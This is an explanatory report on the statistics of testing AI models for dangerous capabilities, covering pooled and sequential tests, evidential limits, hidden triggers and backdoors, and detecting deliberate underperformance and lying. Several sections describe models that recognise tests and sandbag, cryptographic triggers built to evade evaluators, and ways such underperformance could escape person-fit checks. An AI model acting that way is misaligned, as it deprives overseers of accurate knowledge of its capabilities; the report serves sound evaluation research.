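When setup accounts for most of the cost, running probes in pools of ten saves money as long as each probe keeps more than about 19% of its success rate. When the probes themselves account for most of the cost, each must keep more than about 91%. For long agent tasks, even mild interference between probes would make it more expensive to support claims that capabilities are absent with pooled tests than with separate ones.

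The evaluator also has to know what fraction of the success rate remains after pooling, which is hard to measure in a pilot when rates are this low. Estimating a pooled rate of 0.5% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 5,000 queries, more than the separate tests would. A pilot on capabilities with success rates near 30% fits the query budget, but the evaluator must then assume that pooling reduces a 1% success rate no more, proportionally, than it reduces those higher rates. That assumption is doubtful, because a model that can barely do a task may depend heavily on the reasoning that shared prompts cut short.

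Pooling doesn't make a true claim easier to support. If all ten capabilities have rates of 0.1%, well below the threshold, the chance that the test produces no successes is still only 5%, whether the capabilities are pooled or separate.

Evaluators sometimes watch long transcripts for any dangerous behaviour instead of testing a fixed list. For this case, *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) bounds the rate of the most common behaviour that has not yet appeared.

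### Several steps and many attempts

A success rate below 1% can still mean a high risk if an attacker can try repeatedly. At a rate of 1%, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. To claim with 95% confidence that this chance is below 1%, an evaluator would need about 29,800 failures without a success.

If a harm requires several steps, the evaluator may need far fewer runs. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tests that start an agent from a prepared state at each step of a task. When every step is necessary and their outcomes share no common cause, the evaluator can multiply the upper limits on the steps' success rates. By their formula, two failed runs at each of four steps, or eight in all, support the claim that a single pass through the task succeeds less than 1% of the time. Ruling out a 1%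 success rate at one step takes 299 failed runs.

How many attempts evaluators can treat as low-risk after a run of failures depends on how much progress the agent loses each time it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a 2024 test in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four steps. Counting each try at a step as one attempt, they calculated how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 169 attempts (185 with a computer-assisted proof) if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. An attacker who can save a compromised machine and resume the next day is closer to the second case.

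The saving disappears if one hidden condition determines success at every step. Suppose that in 1% of campaigns the agent hits on an approach that makes all its attempts succeed, and otherwise they all fail. Each step then has a 1% success rate, and so does the whole task, whereas multiplying the step rates together would give a much lower figure. Evaluators can't detect this by testing the steps separately. They also can't tell whether the prepared states match those an agent would reach by itself, or whether it could skip a step.

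### Why peeking inflates error, and how betting repairs it

An evaluator may want to watch the results and stop as soon as they are clear. With the rule of 299 failures, this does not raise the error rate if the evaluator gives up the claim at the first success. The error rate rises if they retest the model after a success and still allow themselves to make the claim.

Suppose the true rate is exactly 1%. An evaluator who does 299 runs has a 5% chance of seeing no successes and wrongly claiming that the rate is below 1%. After one success, they extend the test to 473 runs, where one success is allowed. After two, they extend it to 628, where two are allowed. Each cut-off would be correct if the evaluator had planned a single test of that length, but the total chance of a wrong claim rises to 7.6% with two checks and 9.3% with three. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing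 of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test forever is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

Anytime-valid tests keep their error rate wherever the evaluator stops. One way to build them is to treat the test as a series of bets against the hypothesis that the rate is at least 1%:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Choose a lower rate that the model might really have, such as 0.1%.
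3. After each failure, multiply the stake by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009.
4. After each success, multiply it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.
5. Claim that the rate is below 1% if the stake reaches 20.

If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the bets break even on average. At any higher rate, they lose money on average. Under Ville's inequality, such a stake has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every run and stop at any time. Statisticians call a stake with this property an e-process.

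With these bets, the stake reaches 20 after 332 straight failures. One success along the way delays the claim until run 587. The rule of 299 failures amounts to betting the whole stake on the model never succeeding. The stake then reaches 20 sooner, but a single success reduces it to zero.

These multipliers are the likelihood ratios in the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald introduced in 1945. Wald's test also has a lower limit, at which the evaluator stops and gives up the claim. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the test to claims that a capability is absent, and report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the claim is true, with the same error guarantees.

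How much the bets save depends on which fixed test they replace. For a model with a true success rate of 0.1%, the bets above take about 445 runs on average. A fixed test with at least a 95% chance of supporting the claim for this model needs 628, so the bets save 29%. For a model that never succeeds, the bets take 332 runs, while the simplest fixed test takes 299. No other method can do much better than 299, because a theorem by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues implies that any valid test of "below 1%", adaptive or not, needs an average of at least 298 failures from such a model. The 40% saving must therefore be relative to a larger fixed test, probably one that tolerates some successes.

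Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also reanalysed published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a capability had too few trials to support that claim at the thresholds their accompanying policies implied.

Evaluators can also save money by stopping individual runs partway, but only if the event that decides the result comes early. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error when that event comes at the end. By its formula, an evaluator who planned 100 runs but can pay for only 50 full-length ones faces a typical error of at least four percentage points in the worst case, however they allocate the budget. Long agent tasks can come close to this case, because the model may retrieve the hidden file only in its last few steps.

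### What an adaptive audit can conclude

Zhou and colleagues use betting to audit AI systems adaptively. They look for failure modes, which are groups of inputs where the system scores below a required level. For dangerous capabilities, evaluators could use the same method to look for groups of tasks where the success rate is too high.

Each audit tests two opposing hypotheses. The first is that every sufficiently large group of inputs meets the required score. If the auditor rejects it, they have found a failure mode. The second is that the auditor's strategy will settle on failing groups within a budget of *m* observations. If the auditor rejects it, the system has passed this particular audit.

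An auditor can find a failure mode at any time but can't pass a system early. Zhou and colleagues prove that before observation *m*, no anytime-valid test can pass a system with probability above its permitted error rate. A strategy that has found nothing so far might still succeed later, and its early results look the same as those of a strategy that never will.

Their abstract says that audits can reach rigorous conclusions "with as few as 20 observations". That figure depends on favourable conditions. One simulation required 85% accuracy on science questions, and the simulated system's accuracy on chemistry fell as low as 25% to 40%. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could confirm it in 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who had to learn where to look generally needed more, as did those who tested a system with no weakness. Distinguishing a success rate of 1% from one of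 0.1% takes hundreds of observations because each one provides so little evidence.

Zhou and colleagues also audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% of the time depending on the category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without prior information about which they were.

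Passing an audit is evidence about the whole system only if the auditor would eventually find any failure mode that exists. In the simulations, auditors using fixed strategies often passed systems that had a failure mode. Each verdict was true of that audit, but a reader could easily mistake it for proof that the system was sound.

Sequential tests in other fields also save the most samples when there is something to find. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (González et al.) reduced the number of samples needed to detect a privacy violation from 50,000 to a few hundred. Evaluators who have an earlier model's results can use the anytime-valid test in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) to check whether a new version behaves differently, including in its dangerous capabilities.

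### How many settings one set of tests can cover

A model may have to be safe in many settings, such as attacks on web servers, phones and industrial controllers. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask how many tests it takes to estimate the average result in all of them at once.

If the settings have nothing in common, the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of settings, *m*. If they overlap, the evaluator can draw all the tasks from one shared distribution *q* and reuse each result. For setting *i*, a result on task *z* gets the weight *p*ᵢ(*z*)/*q*(*z*), where *p*ᵢ(*z*) is how often that task comes up in the setting. The number of tests needed is then at most of order

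(1 + *V*) ln(*m*/*δ*)/*ε*²

where *ε* is the permitted error in each estimate and *δ* is the chance of exceeding it anywhere. *V* is the χ²-radius, which measures how badly the best shared distribution fits the setting it fits worst. For a given *q*, the fit to setting *i* is the sum of *p*ᵢ(*z*)²/*q*(*z*) over all tasks, minus 1.

Ten settings with no tasks in common give 1 + *V* = 10, so sharing saves nothing. If each setting instead uses an evenly weighted half of one task bank, 1 + *V* is at most 2, however many settings there are. The number of settings then matters only through the logarithm. Wu and colleagues prove that the logarithm is unavoidable in general, and that the dependence on *V* is too, provided that no setting puts far more weight on very rare tasks than the shared distribution does.

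These guarantees cover estimates of any rate, so they require many queries to support a claim that a capability is absent. With a permitted error of one percentage point, 1/*ε*² is already 10,000. Fewer queries are enough if all of them fail. Suppose no setting gives any task more than twice its weight in the shared distribution. A success rate of 1% in any setting then means at least 0.5% on the shared tasks, so 598 straight failures on those tasks rule out a 1% rate in every setting at once. A pool that halves success rates requires the same number of queries, but here each query holds only one probe, so there is no interference.

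Claims about every possible input are much harder to support. Wu and colleagues represent the model as a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates with *n* yes-or-no inputs, and ask how many inputs make it fail. If

*T*(2*M* + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²,

no evaluator with *T* queries can estimate that number to within *M* for every circuit of modest size, even with a one-in-three chance of error. The theorem applies to large *n*. Putting *n* = 40 into the formula for illustration, a million queries could not reliably distinguish a circuit with no failing inputs from one with about 275,000, out of roughly a trillion. Choosing queries adaptively doesn't help, because every query returns the same answer until one happens to land on a failing input. A hidden trigger in a language model poses the same problem.

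The theorem is about the worst case. Wu and colleagues point out that some restricted models are easy to check, because any error they make must affect half of all inputs. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about all inputs therefore needs a reason to think the model behaves similarly on tested and untested inputs.

### The evidential ceiling

Kaur asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. She defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result from a given budget can shift the odds of elevated versus acceptable risk. Her examples concern harmful outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to successes on dangerous tasks.

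Suppose elevated risk means a harm rate of *p* and acceptable risk means half that rate. After *n* harmless responses, the odds of elevated risk are multiplied by

[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

With 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench) and *p* = 0.1%, the factor is 0.77, so someone who began with even odds would still put the probability of elevated risk at about 44%. The table gives the number of harmless responses each claim requires.

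| Claim | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most a 5% chance of a clean result if the rate is *p* | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds shift tenfold toward acceptable risk | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The last two rows need more prompts because they compare *p* with half of *p*, and a model at either rate will often produce a clean result. The required shift depends on the stakes. Someone who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a hundredfold shift in those odds before releasing the model.

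Kaur compared eight evaluation suites with these requirements. At a harm rate of 1%, seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to meet the 5% standard. At 0.1%, none has enough, since the largest has 2,100. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would give no harmful responses on AdvBench 59% of the time, and none on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. An evaluator needs about 3,700 for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

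The audit covers the size of the suites but not their quality. Kaur assumed the harm rates and treated the prompts as independent, which favours the suites. One suite, XSTest, measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and another, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test. The comparison is therefore most useful for checking the most that a given number of prompts could show.

She also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a harmful one. If the elevated harm rate is 1%, a model at that rate should produce about five harmful responses to 520 prompts, so seeing none strongly favours acceptable risk. Seeing one also favours it, but less strongly. When the elevated rate is below about 0.13%, a single harmful response is stronger evidence than a clean result. These findings concern how often a model does harm rather than whether it can.

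### Does the ceiling apply to adaptive red teaming?

The formula for a clean result assumes fixed prompts, but Kaur says it also covers adaptive red teaming if the harm rates are replaced with two others: *q*₁, the chance that the whole procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and *q*₀, the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. Each failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, one failed campaign cuts the odds to a ninth. The same reduction would take roughly 4,400 fixed prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If both rates are 0.9, a failed campaign doesn't change the odds.

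A campaign of 100 prompts counts as one trial here, because each prompt depends on the previous one. The evaluator also has to measure *q*₁ on a reference model known to have the capability. If the procedure succeeds in nine of ten campaigns on the reference model, the 95% lower limit on *q*₁ is only about 61%. At that limit, a failed campaign cuts the odds that the new model has the capability by a factor of 2.3 instead of nine. This still assumes that the capability is as easy to elicit from the new model as from the reference model.

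The formula holds for adaptive campaigns, but Kaur's claim that rare harms are impossible to certify might not. She assumes that no one could run more than 100,000 independent trials, and concludes that a clean result can't even halve the odds when the harm rate is below about 0.0014%. This relies on the number of prompts growing as 1/*p*. Kaur acknowledges that it might grow more slowly with adaptive elicitation, and calls this the most important open question for her theorems. She suggests that adaptivity would probably tighten the limit, for instance if a model follows a single strategy once it detects a test, but says this is not a proof.

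Whether adaptive search can beat the limit seems to depend on how much each response reveals about what to try next. Suppose one prompt in a million draws out a dangerous capability. An evaluator choosing prompts at random would need about three million failures in a row to rule out a rate that high at the 5% level. If each response revealed which half of the remaining prompts to search, 20 queries would find the capability. If all the unsuccessful prompts produced the same refusal, adaptive search would do no better than trying prompts one by one, as in the theorem of Wu and colleagues. Real models probably fall between these extremes, since a partly successful exploit or a partial answer often suggests what to try next. Evaluators can test this on reference models with known rare capabilities by measuring how the number of queries needed to find a capability grows as it becomes rarer.

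## Rare behaviour and deliberate underperformance

Nine failures normally suggest that a model lacks a capability, and a negative result on a pooled test normally rules out every member of the pool. These inferences fail if the model behaves dangerously only on rare inputs, such as prompts containing a particular phrase, or if it deliberately underperforms during tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

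Efficient designs can make both problems worse. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always fails those, but succeeds at a task in 30% of its other attempts. Its success rate in the evaluation is then 3%, and nine attempts miss the capability 76% of the time instead of 4%. Each such miss affects only one capability if capabilities are tested separately, but in binary splitting one wrong negative can clear a pool of 64. An adaptive test can spread the error further, because it uses the model's failures to predict results on tasks it never ran. A prompt that combines eight unrelated dangerous tasks is probably also easier to recognise as a test than a prompt containing just one of them.

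### How many queries a hidden trigger can survive

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how little an evaluator can learn about rare behaviour from a model's outputs alone. In this theory, the model has an internal switch that is on for a small share ε of test queries and a larger share δ of queries in real use. When the switch is off, the model's outputs match those of a safe model. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that is rarely tested in snow but whose owner lives where it snows constantly.

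If the evaluator draws *m* test queries at random, the chance that at least one turns the switch on is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is never more than *m*ε. If none does, the evaluator sees exactly what a safe model would produce. At ε = 0.001, it takes 1,000 queries on average to turn the switch on once, 2,996 for a 95% chance of doing so, and 4,606 for a 99% chance. The calculation is nearly the same as for a run of failures.

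Srivastava also proves a lower limit on the error in any estimate of the risk in real use. For the worse of two models, one safe and one with the switch, the average error is at least

(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

where *L* is the difference in average harm between switch on and switch off, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table uses ε = 0.001 and the most extreme case, in which δ and *L* are both 1.

| Queries | *m*ε | Chance of hitting the trigger | Minimum average error |
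|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.23 |
| 900 | 0.9 | 59% | 0.10 |
| 2,996 | 3.0 | 95% | 0.01 |
| 4,606 | 4.6 | 99% | 0.002 |

The 900 queries in the running example provide less evidence than the table suggests, because they consist of 100 probes, each run nine times. If the trigger depends on the wording of the prompt, the repeats add nothing, and the evaluator misses it 90% of the time. The real error can also exceed the minimum, because the proof compares two models whose risks are already known. An evaluator who finds a trigger still has to learn how often users will encounter it.

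Choosing queries adaptively doesn't help in the worst case. Srivastava gives every possible input a random number between 0 and 1, and the switch turns on for inputs with numbers below ε. The numbers come from a formula that makes any *m* of them independent, so earlier responses don't help predict whether the next input is a trigger. With ε = 0.001, 125 queries hit a trigger at most 12.5% of the time, whatever strategy the evaluator uses. But the corresponding minimum error is only about 0.0002, because randomly scattered triggers are on average as rare in real use as in tests.

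Srivastava uses cryptography to make the trigger common in use but almost impossible to find. The model contains a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and it triggers the switch when the function converts the second part into the first. Someone with the key can construct such an input every time, while an evaluator without it can only guess. This result relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. It also requires that the evaluator can't compute the function, because otherwise they could choose a second part and calculate the first part that matches it.

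Srivastava's extension to triggers that only partly change the output is less reliable, because its formula for adaptive evaluators gives a minimum error of zero in the case where it should match the main theorem.

### Why adaptive tests can still save queries

Adaptive tests save queries by exploiting structure, such as correlations between tasks or similar responses to similar prompts. Srivastava deliberately uses random numbers to remove both, so the theorems don't contradict the savings researchers have measured on benchmarks. Srivastava also notes that the theorems don't imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers.

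Suppose a model writes working exploits only when the prompt is in one particular language, and 0.1% of the evaluator's test prompts are in that language. Random sampling needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of including one. An evaluator who suspects that language matters could try 100 languages in 100 queries. Methods for finding backdoors, triggers that someone deliberately trained into a model, also rely on assumptions about what to look for. Some search for unusual clusters in the model's internal activity, and others test whether small changes to an input alter the response.

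Pooling could help or hurt. If any single probe can set off the trigger, putting ten in each query raises ε from 0.1% to about 1%. But if the trigger depends on the whole prompt, a combined prompt may never match it.

A result about reinforcement learning in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) has the same limits. In the paper, an auditor has to work out which policy, or rule for choosing actions, an agent follows. Many policies can earn nearly the same reward but behave differently in rare situations.

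In the paper's main example, the environment sends the agent down one of *M* branches at random. There are *M* possible policies, all with the same reward, and each takes an unusual action on a different branch. Querying a branch reveals the policy only if the policy takes its unusual action there. After *n* queries, the auditor identifies the policy with probability at most (*n* + 1)/*M*. With 1,000 branches, the auditor needs at least 949 queries to be right 95% of the time.

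"Exponentially hard" means that the number of queries doubles with each additional yes-or-no fact needed to specify the policy. The number of possible policies also doubles, so twenty facts distinguish about a million policies. Shihab and colleagues prove exponential hardness only when the possible policies are numerous and each query can rule out very few of them. If the twenty facts were separate habits, each visible in one query, twenty queries would be enough to identify the policy.

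Noise further increases the number of samples needed. Suppose an agent takes a dangerous action 30% of the time in one of 1,000 situations and never in the other 999. By their proof, telling this agent from a harmless one takes at least about 2,500 samples if the two error rates may total no more than one third. If the agent instead takes the action 2% of the time in one situation and 1% of the time in the others, the minimum rises to about 285,000. Developers can make the audit easier by keeping the agent close to a trusted reference during training, which Shihab and colleagues show sharply shrinks the set of possible policies.

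### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

An evaluator can get more information from each query by measuring how close it comes to producing the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, although a single test would almost certainly record a refusal. Their method uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more queries:

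1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a sample.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

*Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that one query in *n* exceeds. A straight line means that −log₁₀ *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. If one query in 100 exceeds 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁴, then −log₁₀ *Q*(*n*) has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Two more tenfold increases in *n* take it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so one query in 100,000 should have an elicitation probability above about 1.7%.

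Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, and compared the forecasts with results from much larger sets. The baseline fits a log-normal curve to the whole sample instead of a line to its tail. Errors in the table are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

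| Measure | Tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the share of queries above a threshold, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Average error for the chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

When forecasts were extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten, as were 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability. If the 72% figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Such forecasts can warn of a risk, but they are too unreliable to support a claim that a behaviour is absent.

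Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which a developer can read directly from the model's word probabilities. An evaluator who sees only text has to sample each query repeatedly. A smaller test sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku this way, with at least 100 responses per query, and the forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would pass 50%. Sampling 100 responses to each of 1,000 queries takes 100,000 runs, which would cost $1 million at AISI's average for agent tasks. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the highest.

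The forecasts can also help an evaluator decide how to spend a budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attack prompts. They chose the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, accuracy rose to 79%.

The method assumes that the sample reaches far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold, and that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. A trigger like Srivastava's breaks the first assumption. With ε = 0.001, a sample of 100 queries contains no trigger 90% of the time, and the ten highest scores then all come from queries on which the model behaves identically to a safe model. The second assumption fails if an attacker adapts to the model's responses.

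Later work has tested the approach only in part. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 309 questions with 25 paraphrases each, and forecast the worst results among 70% of these prompts (the deployment set) from the other 30% (the sample). The forecasts were reliable, but the test was easier because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the sample. It was easier still if paraphrases of the same question appeared in both sets. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the method outside language models and trains a system so that its worst failures become easier to forecast.

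Other researchers estimate rare probabilities directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using its estimates in the forecasts, since better estimates of elicitation probabilities should improve the fitted line. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts trigger a severe behaviour and which regions of prompt space those prompts come from. It argues that simulating ordinary use, as OpenAI does, loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

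### Detecting a model that underperforms

A model that underperforms selectively may produce an odd pattern of successes and failures. Suppose its estimated ability implies a 95% chance of passing an easy task, 50% for a medium one and 5% for a hard one. The probability of passing only the easy task is then 45%, while the probability of passing only the hard task is about 0.1%, although the total score is the same. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a pattern is, given the ability estimate. The version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, *l*_z, takes the log-probability of the whole pattern, subtracts its expected value and divides by its standard deviation.

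They tested it on 196 items from HarmBench, where the desired response is a refusal. A system prompt told models that they were under evaluation and should act with maximum caution. This instruction applied to every item, to the category of harm where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The auditors flagged any run whose *l*_z was lower than that of 90% of 171 models without such instructions, which set the false-alarm rate at 10%.

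| Where the instruction applied | Runs | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Every item | 31 | 35% |
| Weakest category | 31 | 90% |
| Items with the trigger phrase | 30 | 97% |

Person-fit missed most runs in which the instruction applied everywhere, because a model that becomes more cautious on every item looks like one that is naturally cautious. Comparing the model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these runs. The ability estimate in these runs typically moved by 1.69 units, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 when the instruction applied selectively. The comparison is therefore much less sensitive to selective changes, and person-fit is needed to detect those. Together, the two tests caught between 94% and 97% of runs in each group.

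With about 30 runs per group, the true detection rates for person-fit could be about 15 percentage points lower than measured. The 10% false-alarm rate is for person-fit alone, and adding a second test can only raise it. Even at 10%, false alarms outnumber real cases when few models deliberately underperform. If one model in 20 underperformed deliberately and the test caught 90% of them, only about a third of flagged models would be real cases.

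The experiment also did not test for hidden capabilities. The models refused more under evaluation, which made them look safer, but they weren't hiding an ability to do dangerous tasks. The same statistics could reveal a model that fails easy hacking tasks and passes hard ones, but they would probably miss one that fails every task above a chosen difficulty, because it would look like a weaker model. Comparing its ability with an earlier estimate would help only if someone had measured it before it began to underperform. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested only models that followed prompts, and say their experiments do not show whether the methods would catch a model trained to evade them.

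An earlier estimate also no longer applies if the access point now serves a different model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared one access point's responses with those from two months earlier and found that a third of the results on TruthfulQA had changed. Ordinary variation would explain about 2%. An evaluator should therefore keep old responses as well as scores.

Short adaptive tests provide little evidence for these checks because they skip the easy items on which a failure would stand out. Person-fit worked about as well with 100 HarmBench items as with 196, but 100 items is still ten times the length of the shortest adaptive tests. An evaluator can add some easy tasks, especially ones the previous model solved reliably, and investigate unexpected failures before accepting any claim that the model lacks a capability.

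### What access to a model's internals buys

Evaluators with access to a model's internal activity may need fewer queries, because they can train a small classifier on that activity to detect when the model is lying or when a hidden switch is on.

Srivastava proves that a detector can make the number of samples needed independent of how rare the trigger is in tests. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, about 62,000 samples from tests and as many from real use are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.05, with a 5% chance of failure. Part of the benefit over testing outputs alone comes from the samples of real use, which the evaluator restricted to outputs did not have, rather than from access to the model's internals. If the trigger were active in half of all real queries, a sample of five would reveal it 97% of the time without any detector, provided the evaluator could recognise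 the harmful outputs.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the trade-off by training detectors for three audit tasks. They varied how much of the model each detector could see, how many queries it had and how large the detector was. They scored two of the tasks with AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

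The lie-detection task used four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training data, the system prompt contained instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. The detector received the user's question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

| Information available to the detector | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply and word probabilities, no hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
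| The same plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, access to one layer improved detection more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer raised AUROC by 0.01 or less. A developer might therefore be able to offer useful access without exposing the whole model. Results varied by model. Using only the text of the reply, AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, and for Mistral, extra data could make up for missing layers. With 3,000 transcripts, making the detector 25 times as large raised AUROC by at most 0.035.

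The other tasks show that the value of access depends on what the auditor wants to know. One was to detect when a developer had reported a small classifier's response to a different input. Detectors given only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however much data they had. Adding the classifier's raw score and hidden layers raised AUROC by about 0.19 in total. The remaining task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries and larger detectors helped much more than access did, because the outputs already contained the necessary information. A capability's success rate is also an average over outputs, so access to internals probably saves few queries when the model isn't deliberately underperforming. It is more likely to help an evaluator decide whether the model is deliberately underperforming.

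Outside investigators often get little access of any kind. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three external researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved.

Even full access did not produce a general lie detector. With all the layers and 3,000 transcripts, average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie in the training data but 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, in which models changed their answers under pressure to avoid harm, AUROC fell to about chance for Llama and Mistral. Extra training data often slightly worsened performance on new kinds, perhaps because the detectors learned details specific to the original lies.

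In another of the new kinds, the model denies knowing an answer after the user states a harmful intention, which closely resembles underperformance on a dangerous-capability test. An evaluator who wants to use a detector to catch such underperformance should first try it on forms of underperformance absent from its training data, using models whose real abilities are known.
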